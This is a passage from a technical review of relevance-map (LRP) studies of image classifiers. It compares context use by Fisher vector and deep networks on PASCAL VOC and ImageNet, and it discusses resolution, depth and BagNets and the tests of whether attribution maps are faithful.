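| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
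| Aeroplane | 79.1 | 88.1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Bicycle | 66.4 | 79.7 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Bus | 69.7 | 72.7 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Car | 81.0 | 86.3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Motorbike | 69.3 | 79.3 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Train | 82.7 | 87.1 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Bottle | 27.6 | 35.5 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Chair | 51.9 | 51.0 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Dining table | 58.1 | 64.6 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Potted plant | 28.6 | 50.0 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
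| Sofa | 49.3 | 49.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| TV monitor | 54.3 | 67.1 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Person | 85.1 | 92.4 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Mean of the classes | 60.0 | 71.8 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

On average, the Fisher vector classifier has the higher ratio, but boat, aeroplane and bird account for about three quarters of the difference. Without these three classes, the mean is 0.36 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.33 for the deep network. All three objects often appear against large, uniform areas of water or sky, which a classifier of local texture can recognise easily.

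The Fisher vector classifier has the higher ratio for all six animals. For the five land vehicles, the two classifiers' ratios differ by no more than 0.04. The network has the higher ratio in eight of the twenty classes: bicycle, car, train, bottle, chair, dining table, sofa and person.

A network that ignored context would have ratios close to zero, apart from errors caused by the shape of the boxes. The network's average of 0.30 is well above that, and its ratios reach 0.68 for chair and 0.61 for sofa. Outside boat and aeroplane, the Fisher vector classifier's highest ratio is 0.61, for bird. The measurements therefore support the narrower conclusion that the network relied much less on water and sky than the Fisher vector classifier did, and somewhat less on the surroundings of animals. For furniture, the network seems to have used context at least as much as the Fisher vector classifier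 did.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the furniture result to labels that often occur together. Chairs, sofas and dining tables often appear in the same photograph, so features of one can help predict another. When the target is "chair", a table outside the chair's box counts as context. This explains the high ratios, but it also means that the network used context where the data made it useful.

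The paper also conjectures that higher accuracy may go with greater reliance on the object. For the network, the correlation between average precision and μ across the twenty classes is about −0.57. For the Fisher vector classifier it is close to zero, or about −0.47 without boat and aeroplane, which the paper leaves out for one of its trend lines. The network had no real advantage in accuracy on chairs and sofas, which is consistent with the idea. However, twenty classes is a small sample, and some objects may be both harder to recognise and more likely to appear in cluttered rooms.

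### What the ratio hides

Because μ compares averages per pixel, it can be low even when most of the relevance lies outside the box. In the example with 1,000 pixels, μ was 0.3, but 12 of the 22 units of relevance, or about 55%, lay outside the box. If the box fills a fraction a of the image, the share of relevance outside it is μ(1 − a) / (μ(1 − a) + a).

| μ | Share outside if the box fills 10% | 20% | 50% |
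|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (network mean) | 73% | 55% | 23% |
| 0.43 (Fisher vector mean) | 79% | 63% | 30% |
| 1.08 (Fisher vector, boat) | 91% | 81% | 52% |

For a box that fills a fifth of the image, the two mean ratios correspond to 55% and 63% of the relevance falling outside the box, so both classifiers would count as using context by that measure.

Small artefacts are also hard to detect from averages. The horse class is the clearest example of a classifier relying on an artefact, but the Fisher vector ratio for horses is 0.40, slightly below its mean over all classes. The tag covers few pixels and appears in only a fifth of the images. If the horse's bounding box extends to the corner of the picture, relevance on the tag counts as relevance on the horse.

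The network's lowest ratio, 0.09 for aeroplane, also hides an artefact. Using spectral relevance analysis, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a group of aeroplane maps with strong relevance along the top and bottom borders, where padding had been added to make the photographs square. For a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels, the centre crop keeps some of this padding at both the top and the bottom, about 17 rows each. In aeroplane pictures, these rows are usually plain blue. When they filled the padding with random noise instead, the aeroplane score fell sharply, while filling it with plain sky blue reduced the score much less. They had missed this artefact when they inspected the maps by eye.

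The box can contain more than the object. Bach and colleagues mention aeroplanes photographed during take-off, whose slanted bodies leave much of the box filled with sky. Almost a third of the boat images are also labelled "person", and in the network's maps the people on deck often counted in favour of "boat". Their relevance usually falls inside the boat's box, so it lowers μ even though a person is not part of a boat.

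The ratio also cannot distinguish texture from shape. For sheep, it is low for both classifiers. Bach and colleagues call context an essential component of the Fisher vector classifier when they discuss the grass in the two sheep photographs, but they later list sheep among the classes for which this classifier uses little context. The second statement is the better guide to the class because it describes all the test images with sheep.

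The value of μ also depends on which pixels are counted. In the 2016 formula, P_out and P_in contain all pixels outside and inside the box, although the accompanying text refers to positive relevance. The 2019 version, by Lapuschkin and colleagues, includes only pixels with positive relevance. Suppose 100 of the 200 pixels inside the box and 80 of the 800 outside it have a relevance of 2, and the rest have zero. The 2016 formula gives μ = 0.2 because relevant pixels are much rarer outside the box. The 2019 version gives μ = 1 because the relevant pixels have the same relevance inside and outside.

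A few extreme pixels can dominate either version. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) considers a related measure, the share of all attribution that falls inside the box, but rejects it because plain gradient maps came out best on one network only because a few pixels had extreme scores. It instead takes the n highest-scoring pixels, where n is the number of pixels in the box, and counts how many lie inside the box. This count depends only on how the pixels rank. It still treats background in the corners of the box as part of the object, so the evaluation covers only images whose boxes fill less than a third of the picture.

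The ratio becomes very large when hardly any relevance lies in the box, and *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) warns that it can diverge if the box contains no positive relevance. A few such images can raise the average for a class. For example, three images with ratios of 0.2 and one with 4.4 have a mean of 1.25. Bach and colleagues published only class averages, so it is unclear whether 1.08 is typical of boat photographs.

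### Differences other than architecture

Bach and colleagues attribute the different strategies to the classifiers themselves, above all to the depth of the network. However, the two classifiers also differed in their training data and input, and the researchers used different rules to compute each one's relevance maps.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the ε rule with ε = 100 to divide relevance among the Fisher vector classifier's descriptors, and they specify the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 for the network. In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) show how much the choice of rule can matter. They computed μ from positive relevance only, for the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. One of their methods multiplies each input by its gradient, which they describe as equivalent to LRP with the ε rule for networks of this kind.

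| Method | μ, VGG-16 | μ, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| αβ rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.474 | 0.429 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.524 | 0.299 |
| Input × gradient (ε rule) | 0.691 | 0.689 |

For ResNet-50, changing the method moves the ratio from 0.299 to 0.689, a shift about three times the average difference between the Fisher vector classifier and the deep network in the 2016 comparison. The choice of rule also changes how ResNet-50 compares with VGG-16. With α = 2 and β = 1, ResNet-50 seems to use far less context, but with input × gradient there is practically no difference.

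The ε rule gave the higher ratio in both networks, and the 2016 comparison used it only for the Fisher vector classifier. The choice of rules may therefore have exaggerated the difference. It is hard to say by how much, because a Fisher vector pipeline is not a deep network and an ε of 100 is unusually large.

Using different rules is reasonable because, as Samek and colleagues point out, models' layers compute different functions, so no single LRP rule works equally well for all of them. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends different settings even among convolutional networks. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Choosing the best rule for each model probably gives the best individual maps, but it doesn't show how much of a difference in μ comes from the rules. Bach and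 colleagues also list the ε rule among their settings for the network, so they could have reported the network's ratios under both rules.

A smaller problem arises at the edges of the bounding boxes, because the Fisher vector maps spread each descriptor's relevance evenly over its region of up to 40 × 40 pixels. If a descriptor is centred on the edge of a box, half of its relevance falls outside the box, even if the pattern it responds to lies entirely on the object. Some relevance from the background falls inside the box in the same way.

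Suppose that in a photograph of 480 × 360 pixels, only descriptors centred in a box of 240 × 240 pixels have any relevance, that the relevance is spread evenly among them, and that they all use the largest region. About 8% of the relevance then falls outside the box, and μ is about 0.04 instead of zero. More would fall outside if the relevance were concentrated along the object's outline, but the effect is still far too small to explain the ratio for boats.

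The difference in training images could matter more, particularly for horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues counted the copyright tags in the VOC 2007 data, on which the Fisher vector classifier was trained, but the network was fine-tuned on VOC 2012. If tags were rarer there, the network had less opportunity to learn them, whatever its architecture. The centre crop also removes about 14 pixels from each side of the padded square, or roughly 28 pixels at the scale of a photograph 500 pixels wide. In the tests, it may therefore have cut off part of a tag in the corner, and the low input resolution could have made the rest hard to detect.

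The most serious confound is the network's earlier training on ImageNet. The ImageNet classes include zebras, sorrel horses and several breeds of cat, so the network had already learned to recognise many of the animals in VOC under more varied conditions. Lapuschkin and colleagues give this as a main reason for the network's focus on objects. In their view, fine-tuning mostly had to regroup features the network already had. The Fisher vector classifier had to learn everything from about 5,000 photographs, in which water was nearly always a good sign of a boat.

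One could separate the effects of architecture and training data by training the network on VOC 2007 alone or by training the Fisher vector classifier on ImageNet as well. Bach and colleagues did neither, but they also compared three networks all trained on ImageNet, which removes the difference in training data.

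## How resolution, depth and receptive field limit the evidence

The three networks were CaffeNet, VGG-CNN-S and GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet was by far the deepest and used the least context. But the networks differ in more than depth, and the effect of depth is easy to confuse with the effects of three quantities that researchers sometimes all call resolution. Input resolution is the number of pixels the classifier receives, which limits how fine a pattern it can detect. Heatmap resolution is the size of the smallest region that gets its own value in a relevance map, and it limits only what a viewer can see. The receptive field limits how large a pattern a single unit can detect. For a photograph of a sheep, a low input resolution removes the curls of the wool, a coarse heatmap blurs wool and outline together, and a small receptive field prevents any unit from responding to the whole outline.

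### Input resolution and the missing wool

In the sheep photographs, CaffeNet's maps showed no relevance on the wool. CaffeNet took lower-resolution input than the Fisher vector classifier, and Bach and colleagues suggest that this low resolution made the wool harder to detect. Their explanation is plausible, since scaling a photograph from 500 to 256 pixels shrinks a curl 8 pixels across to about 4.

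Their experiment cannot show that resolution was the cause, because the network ran at only one input size and differed from the Fisher vector classifier in architecture, training data and use of colour. A better test would train the same network at several input sizes and compare the maps. Shrinking an image removes fine detail and makes each object cover fewer pixels, which matters because a network's filters have a fixed size in pixels. The test would need to separate these two effects.

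In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) separated these effects on accuracy. They trained the same networks on 224 × 224 pixel images, on 32 × 32 pixel images, and on the 32 × 32 images enlarged to 224 × 224, which adds no detail. The table gives each network's ImageNet accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy with the original 224 × 224 images.

| Network | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32, enlarged to 224 × 224 |
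|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15% | 66% |
| ResNet-18 | 46% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 19% | 64% |

Enlarging the images recovered between 40% and 61% of the lost accuracy. In another experiment, Richter and his co-authors placed 32 × 32 pixel photographs on a black 160 × 160 pixel canvas. The network spread its processing across its layers much as it did for the small photographs alone, and quite differently from when the photographs filled the canvas. The object's size in pixels therefore mattered more than the size of the image.

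*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) uses the same technique to measure how closely a network's responses match those of the primary visual cortex. A network trained at 32 pixels scored 0.046 at that size, about 0.015 on larger images with no added detail, and 0.023 on detailed 224-pixel images. The increase in pixels caused the drop, and the added detail partly offset it. The study doesn't measure texture use, but it confirms that "higher resolution" can mean more pixels or more detail.

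For texture, the closest evidence comes from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A model's shape bias is the share of its decisions that match the shape, counting only decisions that match either the shape or the texture. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares seven pairs of CLIP models, which were pretrained to match images with captions and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The models in each pair had the same architecture and source of pretraining data but different input sizes during fine-tuning. In every pair, the model with the larger input had a lower shape bias, by 6 to 12 percentage points. For one vision transformer, the shape bias was 45% at 224 pixels and 33% at 384.

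More pixels went with more use of texture, which fits the explanation by Bach and colleagues. However, even at 224 pixels, the seven models followed texture in 49% to 62% of these decisions. An input of about CaffeNet's size is therefore detailed enough for texture in general, though it may be too coarse for wool in a photograph shrunk to half its width.

Input size also does not affect shape bias in every model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports almost the same shape bias for two versions of a CLIP model before fine-tuning, 60.95% at 224 pixels and 61.52% at 336. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a very large transformer fine-tuned at 384 pixels, the highest recorded for a model at the time.

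Training can matter more than input size. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced the shape bias of the 336-pixel CLIP model from about 60% to 32%. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that training on random crops increased the preference for texture, while adding blur, noise and colour distortion reduced it. A comparison of input sizes therefore has to keep fine-tuning and augmentation constant.

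Patch size also determines how finely a vision transformer divides an image, and researchers can change it without altering the image. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) found that test loss fell steadily as patches shrank from 16 × 16 pixels to one, across several tasks, input resolutions and architectures. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) argues from such results that patch size changes the local patterns a model learns from, as well as the number of patches.

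Transformers with larger patches tend to have a higher shape bias. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), transformers with 32 × 32 patches classified more cue-conflict images by shape than those with 16 × 16 patches, although the models with larger patches did worse on ordinary images. Tu and colleagues report a shape bias of 57.5% for a CLIP model with 32 × 32 patches and 47.3% for one with 16 × 16 patches, both before fine-tuning.

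*FlexiViT* (2022), which trains a single transformer to work with many patch sizes, helps explain this difference. With larger patches, the shape bias rose mainly because the model predicted the texture label less often, rather than the shape label more often. For example, a model that matches the shape in 30 images and the texture in 60 has a shape bias of 33%. If the texture matches fall to 40 and the shape matches stay at 30, the shape bias rises to 43%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) likewise warns that suppressing texture can raise the shape bias without improving a model's representation of shape. A coarse input might therefore explain why CaffeNet did not rely on the wool, but not why it recognised sheep so much better than the Fisher vector classifier did.

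None of these comparisons includes relevance maps from the same network at several input sizes. *Streaming convolutional neural networks for end-to-end learning with multi-megapixel images* (2019) describes networks trained on tissue images at several sizes up to 8192 × 8192 pixels, but it includes maps only for the largest size. One of these maps highlighted an area that matched an annotated breast cancer metastasis.

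### The resolution of the relevance map

The contrast between wool and outline also depends on how finely the relevance map divides the image. In their paper on heatmap resolution, Bach and colleagues introduced a cut-off point in LRP, below which the classifier's computations no longer affect the map. LRP distributes relevance according to each input's contribution until it reaches this point, then spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its receptive field.

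LRP for a convolutional network normally has no cut-off, but users can add one. At the lowest convolution, they divide each unit's relevance evenly among its inputs instead of applying an LRP rule. CaffeNet's first filters measure 11 × 11 pixels, so each first-layer unit's relevance is spread evenly over a region of that size. Placing the cut-off at a higher layer makes the map coarser. Placing it at a fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from every position, would make the map uniform and therefore useless.

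For the Fisher vector classifier, the earlier work had to place the cut-off at the local descriptors. Bach and colleagues moved it lower by calculating a separate relevance for each of a descriptor's 80 numbers, which was possible because each first-moment or second-moment entry of the Fisher vector corresponds to exactly one of these numbers. They then applied LRP to the principal component analysis, which is linear, to obtain relevances for the original 128 SIFT numbers. Finally, they added up the eight relevances for each cell of the 4 × 4 grid and spread the total evenly over the cell's pixels.

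This makes each descriptor's part of the map 16 times finer. If a descriptor's relevance of 2.56 comes entirely from one cell of a 16 × 16 region, that cell's 16 pixels receive 0.16 each and the other 240 receive nothing. Spreading the relevance evenly over the region would give every pixel 0.01.

In the finer maps, both classifiers seemed to rely more on hard edges than on texture, such as the edges of cutlery for "dining table". Bach and colleagues attribute this to the network's training and to the design of SIFT, which the Fisher vector classifier uses. For "chair", the finer map showed that the Fisher vector classifier mostly used the structure of the chair itself, which was hard to see in the coarse map. The network's evidence for "chair" in living-room scenes included a chandelier. In a photograph of a dog in snow, the Fisher vector classifier responded to dark pebbles as well as to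 the dog's eyes, while the network responded to a face-like arrangement of eyes with a nose below them.

These observations fit poorly with the conclusion that the Fisher vector classifier used wool and context while the network used the outline and ignored context. Both the observations and the conclusion come from the same group, and the average precisions are the same, so the classifiers were probably the same too. The chandelier is also consistent with the network's outside-inside relevance ratio, which was highest for chairs.

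The resolution of the maps may explain part of the conflict. A coarse Fisher vector map spreads the relevance of an edge over up to 40 × 40 pixels, so relevance from a strong edge can appear to come from the surface next to it. A fine map can cause the opposite error. Wool, for example, consists of many small edges, so relevance on the curls can look like a preference for edges over texture. Edges and texture are hard to tell apart at a scale of a few pixels. Both papers also interpret only a few example photographs.

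Heatmap resolution is largely independent of input resolution. Even the finer Fisher vector maps were less sparse than the neural network's, although the network received smaller images.

### Depth

Bach and colleagues compared CaffeNet, VGG-CNN-S and GoogLeNet on the validation images of the 2012 ImageNet contest. The comparison covers only two depths, because CaffeNet and VGG-CNN-S each have eight layers with weights and GoogLeNet has 22. GoogLeNet had the lowest outside-inside relevance ratio and the sparsest maps. In a photograph of a scooter, for example, it responded less than the other two networks to the irrelevant edge between dark trees and the sky.

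Bach and colleagues note that the types of layer could also affect how sparse the maps are, so depth may not be the reason for the difference. GoogLeNet consists of inception modules, which apply filters of several sizes in parallel. Like VGG-CNN-S, it also has smaller filters in its first layer than CaffeNet and moves them in smaller steps. GoogLeNet is also much more accurate than CaffeNet. Its top-5 error is 6.6%, against 19.6% for CaffeNet, meaning that the correct label is missing from its five highest-scoring classes for fewer images.

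Bach and colleagues inspected the bounding boxes and found that many in ImageNet cover much less of the object than those in PASCAL VOC do. They say this is why all three networks had higher ratios on ImageNet than CaffeNet had on VOC. The small boxes could also distort the ranking of the networks. If a box covers only the middle of a scooter, a network that uses the whole scooter has relevance outside the box, while one that uses a few details in the middle does not, even if neither uses the street. GoogLeNet's sparser maps could therefore lower its ratio even if it uses context as much as the other networks do.

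The result may also depend on the attribution method, as the comparison of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by Nam and colleagues did.

Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) studied depth by comparing relevance maps for CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 on 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*. The filters in these networks' lower layers differ greatly in size, so the researchers used a cut-off to give the maps a similar resolution. The best versions of the networks classified gender correctly in 90.6%, 91.7% and 92.6% of cases, respectively. All three recognised women mainly by the hairline and eyes and men by the lower half of the face, but CaffeNet tended to concentrate more on isolated features.

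The paper concludes that accuracy increases with depth and that deeper networks have more structured maps. The first conclusion is only roughly true, because VGG-16 has fewer layers than GoogLeNet but classified gender better. The second does not clearly match the ImageNet comparison, in which the deepest network had the sparsest maps. The face study does not measure how much the networks use context, so it cannot confirm that deeper networks use less of it.

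Depth alone does not determine which evidence a network uses, because pretraining changed the maps even when the architecture stayed the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that GoogLeNet trained from random weights picked out single features, such as eyebrows and lips for women or the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. After pretraining on ImageNet, it used larger parts of the face. When predicting age, VGG-16 responded more to the background and clothing after pretraining on ImageNet than after pretraining on faces.

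### Receptive field and BagNets

Adding layers usually enlarges the receptive field, but a larger field is not always useful. Richter and colleagues trained VGG networks on 32 × 32 pixel photographs and measured how well each layer's output predicted the class. Once the receptive field exceeded the photograph's size, further layers hardly improved the prediction. Later designs change the receptive field in other ways. For example, ConvNeXt uses larger filters and Swin applies attention within windows.

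Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, separated depth from receptive field by building deep networks, called BagNets, that process only small regions. They started from the 50-layer ResNet-50, reduced its downsampling and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the features at one position without using its neighbours. As a result, the receptive field in the last convolutional layer measures only 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels, depending on the version.

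For every patch of this size, the network computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier converts them into a score for each ImageNet class. The score of the whole image is the average over all patches:

s_c = (1/N) · Σₚ (w_c · h(xₚ) + b_c)

Here N is the number of patches, h(xₚ) is the list of features for patch p, and w_c and b_c are the weights and bias for class c. The patches overlap, but the formula does not include their positions, so a BagNet cannot use their arrangement. Similarly, a Fisher vector without a spatial pyramid cannot use the arrangement of its descriptors.

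Since the score is a sum with one term per patch, each patch's contribution is its own term. If an image had four patches that scored 8, 2, −1 and 3 for "sheep", its score would be their average, 3, and the patches would contribute 2, 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75. The heatmap is exact for whole patches and requires no propagation rule or stabiliser. Within a patch, the network is still nonlinear, so the heatmap doesn't show which of the 33 × 33 pixels mattered.

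With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the image, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of ImageNet images. AlexNet, the deep network that won the 2012 contest, scored about the same. With 33 × 33 patches, each 2.2% of the image, the figure was 87.6%. Earlier classifiers based on local features had reached at most about 75%. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy on ImageNet without seeing the whole outline of any object too large to fit in a patch.

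In the heatmaps, most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects or on parts such as the eyes and legs of animals. The BagNets largely ignored backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer, but they did use some context. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish in photographs. In another image, the network misclassified a green cucumber as an apple because of the edges of the cut pieces.

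These heatmaps weaken two inferences from the 2016 comparison. A BagNet can have relevance all along an object's border although it cannot detect the complete outline, so relevance along a sheep's border does not show that CaffeNet modelled the animal's exact shape. The BagNets also show that a classifier with a small receptive field need not rely heavily on context, so the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on water may be due more to its small training set or fixed descriptors than to a small receptive field.

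Networks with large receptive fields don't necessarily work like BagNets, so Brendel and Bethge tested several of them. They scrambled images by generating new versions with similar local features in a different arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. This scrambling method doesn't work for ResNet or for DenseNet, another deep convolutional design.

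In another experiment, researchers masked a quarter of each image by replacing separate patches with their average colour. In a BagNet, masking patches that are far enough apart lowers the score by the sum of the drops from masking each patch alone. VGG-16 behaved almost the same way when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks deviated more from this rule, which suggests that they combine evidence from distant parts of the image.

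In a final test, Brendel and Bethge used different heatmaps to choose 100 small patches, together covering about an eighth of the image, and masked them. The table shows the average probability the network still gave to the class it had originally predicted. A lower value means the heatmap was better at finding the evidence. DeepLIFT is another propagation method. BagNet-17, which uses 17 × 17 patches, was the best of the three BagNets in this test.

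| Network tested | LRP, ε rule | DeepLIFT | Heatmap from BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.545 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.614 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.571 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a similar strategy to BagNets, at least in part. The evidence is strongest for VGG-16, since the deeper networks kept more of their confidence after masking. The attribution methods LRP and DeepLIFT had full access to the network under test, yet a heatmap from a different network better identified the regions its predictions depended on.

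## Tests of whether relevance maps reflect the model

A difference between two networks' relevance maps may come from the attribution method rather than the networks, because the method can miss evidence that a network uses. For example, Binder and colleagues noticed that GoogLeNet's maps for animals concentrate more on faces than CaffeNet's do. GoogLeNet may rely more on faces, but LRP may also work better on one network than on the other. Inspecting the maps can't settle this, because nobody knows beforehand what the correct map looks like. Researchers instead change the image or the model and check whether the map predicted the effect.

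### Pixel flipping

If a map ranks regions correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones should lower the classifier's score quickly. The original LRP paper tried this on handwritten digits by inverting nearly black-and-white pixels, which gave the test its name. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replace the most relevant region with random noise, record the score, move on to the next region, and so on. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over all images:

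AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 10 for "sheep", and destroying the head, fleece, legs and grass lowers the score by 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively.

| Order of removal | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | AOPC |
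|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Average over all orders | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Least relevant first | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The falls in the first row are 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, and their average gives an AOPC of 30/5 = 6. This score means little without comparing it to the 5 that a random order achieves. The formula also varies between papers. Bach and colleagues leave out the starting point and divide by the number of steps, which would give 30/4 = 7.5 for the same map.

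Samek and his co-authors used regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the first 100, about 16% of the image. They repeated this ten times with new noise on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, and the ε rule did slightly better than the αβ rule. Deconvolution, an older method that sends signals backwards through the filters and drops negative values, came second. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on SUN397, a set of scene photographs. The same network's gradient maps beat the random order on photographs from the dataset it was trained on, at least over the first steps.

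Bach and colleagues had to adapt the test for the Fisher vector classifier. A blurred patch can resemble water or sky, which would count as evidence for "boat" or "aeroplane", and random colours create sharp edges that SIFT responds to. They therefore replaced descriptors rather than pixels, drawing the new ones from the Gaussian mixture model. A descriptor drawn this way contributes zero on average to each entry of the raw Fisher vector, so the replacement removes the old evidence without favouring any new evidence.

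Bach and colleagues replaced 10,000 descriptors per image in batches of 100, and repeated this five times for each of 5,774 correct detections. The score fell faster when they replaced descriptors in order of relevance than in random order, so the Fisher vector maps do contain information about the classifier. But random order is a weak baseline, and the test checks only how descriptors are ranked, not whether their relevance should be spread evenly over pixels. For the deep network, they relied on the 2015 results, which include CaffeNet before its fine-tuning on VOC. They never measured the quality of both classifiers' maps on a common scale.

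### Insertion and deletion

Later papers mostly use two variants called deletion and insertion. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), deletion sets pixels to zero in the order of the map, 224 at a time, while insertion starts with an image of zeros and adds the photograph's pixels in the same order. Each variant's value is the area under its score curve, so a good map has a low deletion value and a high insertion value. In the sheep example, the deletion scores 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 average 4, and the insertion scores 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10 average 6. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also reports the difference between the two areas, which would be 2 here.

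Insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant regions first, but in reverse order, if both use the same filling. It still adds information to the deletion test because networks are not linear. In the earlier example, the network needs only one of two tufts of wool. A map that marks only one tuft does very well on insertion, because adding that tuft restores the whole score, but badly on deletion, because the score stays high until the second tuft is removed.

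Both values also depend on how confident the model is, so they are hard to compare between models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* compares a vision transformer before and after pruning, which removes many of the weights. Retraining the pruned model to imitate another network increased the maps' insertion advantage over random maps by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed. But when the insertion value was divided by each model's confidence in the intact image, the pruned models scored worse than the original. Whether pruning appears to improve the maps therefore depends on whether the value is adjusted for confidence.

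### Altered images and retraining

When black squares cover parts of a photograph, the class score may fall because a square hides the sheep's head or because the usual training data contains nothing like the altered image. The unfamiliar image can also push the score up. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines attribution maps produced by an optimiser that searches for whatever raises the class score. When unconstrained maps of this kind were applied to an entirely black image, five convolutional networks and a transformer still predicted the target class in 93% to 100% of cases. The black image contained no evidence for the class, so the evidence was in the map. With one of the constraints that the paper tests, the rate fell to 0.1% or less.

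Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR in 2019. It removes a share of the most relevant pixels from all images, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Retraining ensures that images with missing pixels are no longer unlike the model's training data. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, point out two problems. Each attribution method is tested on a different retrained model, so the comparison between methods isn't fair. The removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the sheep, removing those pixels leaves a sheep-shaped hole, which the new model can learn to recognise.

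Retraining also changes what the test measures. If the new model recognizes the sheep by its legs after the fleece is removed, the legs contained enough information, but the original model may never have used them. Similarly, the classifier that Uijlings and colleagues trained only on surroundings tests how informative the surroundings are, but a model trained on whole images may not use them.

Hesse and colleagues avoid most of this with a single round of fine-tuning. They divide each image into 16 squares and, in half of the training images, blank out one square at random. Because the choice is random, the position of the blank square can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned model can be used for all attribution methods. In the test, they blank out each square in turn and record how much the class score drops. They then add up the map's values within each square and compute the rank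 correlation between these sums and the score drops. A perfect ranking gives 1, while with only four squares, a map that swapped the top two would get 0.8.

Which method looks best depends on the test. The table compares four methods on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM combines the network's last feature maps, weighted by their gradients. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked image. Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path from a baseline image, here one of random values, to the photograph. Higher is better in every column, but the first column has a different scale from the other two.

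| Method | Gradual removal | One square at a time, original network | One square at a time, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Input × gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM performs best when the network has not been trained on similarly altered images, and Integrated Gradients performs best when it has, but the best score is only about 0.25.

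Synthetic images can also provide a known answer. FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset by the same group, consists of artificial birds from which researchers can delete single parts, such as the beak, to find out which parts the model needs. Integrated Gradients did best there too, with a black baseline, but all the standard methods on ResNet-50 scored between 0.48 and 0.59, a much smaller difference than on photographs.

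### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests whether the map for an image changes when the model does. A network's weights store what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. The paper randomises the weights all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer only, and compares the maps before and after. A second test compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the backward pass, failed because its maps did not depend on the model's weights. Such maps can still look convincing because, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes, even an edge detector produces a coherent picture of the object without using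 the classifier.

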